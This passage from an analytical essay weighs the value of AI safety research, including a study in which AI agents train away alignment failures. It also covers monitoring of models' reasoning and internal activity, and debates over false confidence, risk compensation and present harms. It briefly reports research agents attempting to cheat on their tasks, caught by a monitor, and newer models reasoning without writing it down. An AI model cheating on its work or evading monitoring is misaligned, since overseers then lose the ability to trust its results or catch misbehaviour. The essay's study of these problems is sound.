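Suppose $s$ is a tenth and $r_1$ is 86 per cent. If the training prevents no other failures, $r$ is about 9 per cent. If it also prevents 30 per cent of those, $r$ is about 36 per cent. Most of the value therefore depends on how well the training generalises, which the test score does not measure. Kutasov and colleagues say that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action.

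Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) that they had given this kind of work to AI agents. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information, and gave the agents three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for each. For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored the results and rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

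According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvement did not generalise when the agents worked with only one benchmark.

The agents also beat the proposals of 28 experienced human researchers, though the comparison was unequal. Each person had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, so five of them working for 48 hours cost at most $960, plus the computing for training. At that price, a programme could be worth its cost even if $r$ were tiny.

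For common failures with good benchmarks, then, $r$ can be large and $C$ small, and this kind of safety research may soon become a routine part of development. But Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and in those cases the agents had no score to improve. Debugging at IBM similarly left rare faults in the software.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This implies a low $r_2$, at least for many current methods. Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training generalise and others don't. Lindsey's account is consistent with that, but it suggests that the kinds that generalise are hard to find or don't generalise far enough. All these results come from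 Anthropic or its fellowship programme, so it would help if other laboratories repeated them.

Lindsey adds that a safeguard's $r$ can fall over time. Developers now catch much misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down. Lindsey's team is therefore developing ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), first written for his colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Success with today's models is only partial evidence about $r$ for the systems that could cause a catastrophe.

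Estimates of the field's size are rough. In September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related work such as policy. A field that small may still have left important work undone. But headcount is becoming a poor measure of research capacity now that a company can run five research agents for $20 an hour.

### Can safety work make things worse?

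Safety research can give people false confidence. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that AI agents doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone. Much of the work has no clear standard of correctness. In most fields, later experiments or real-world events expose mistakes that everyone missed, but Bowkis and colleagues think alignment is an exception. Chen and colleagues partly avoided the problem by choosing failures that had benchmarks. Even so, a monitoring program found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts of their agents' work.

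People can also be overconfident without any safety research, as AECL was about the Therac-25. Good research often lowers confidence. For example, safety researchers found that training on a test can make its score misleading. The practical remedy is to keep some tests away from whoever does the training, as both Anthropic projects did.

A related worry is that safety research speeds up AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor note that alignment training has been instrumental in making language models commercial products. If safety work removes a fraction $r$ of the risk from each task, and people respond by giving AI $k$ times as many tasks, the fraction of the total risk removed is

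$$1 - k(1-r)$$

If $r$ is a half, doubling use cancels the benefit, and tripling it raises the total risk by half. The extra use also has benefits, and much of it would probably have happened anyway, so only the increase that safety work causes should count in $k$. Funders can also favour projects that do little to make a model more useful, such as better ways of investigating an incident. Some of the problem would remain, because a company that can show its product is safer will usually sell more of it.

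Critics also say that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI is doing now. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, problems such as discrimination, job losses and the concentration of power matter far more than catastrophic risks. Kolt replies that governments have a duty to deal with both, and noted in 2023 that the main regulatory proposals mostly addressed immediate risks. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether such a distraction occurs, using survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. This finding about public concern may not apply to research budgets, because a grant for one project can't also pay for another.

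Some research helps to reduce present harms as well as prevent rare failures. Chen and colleagues' ten failures included social bias, invented facts and breaches of privacy, which already harm people, and the agents worked on these the same way they worked on deception and power-seeking. The conflict is sharper for research on failures that may never happen, because if they don't, the research will have done very little for the people AI is harming today.
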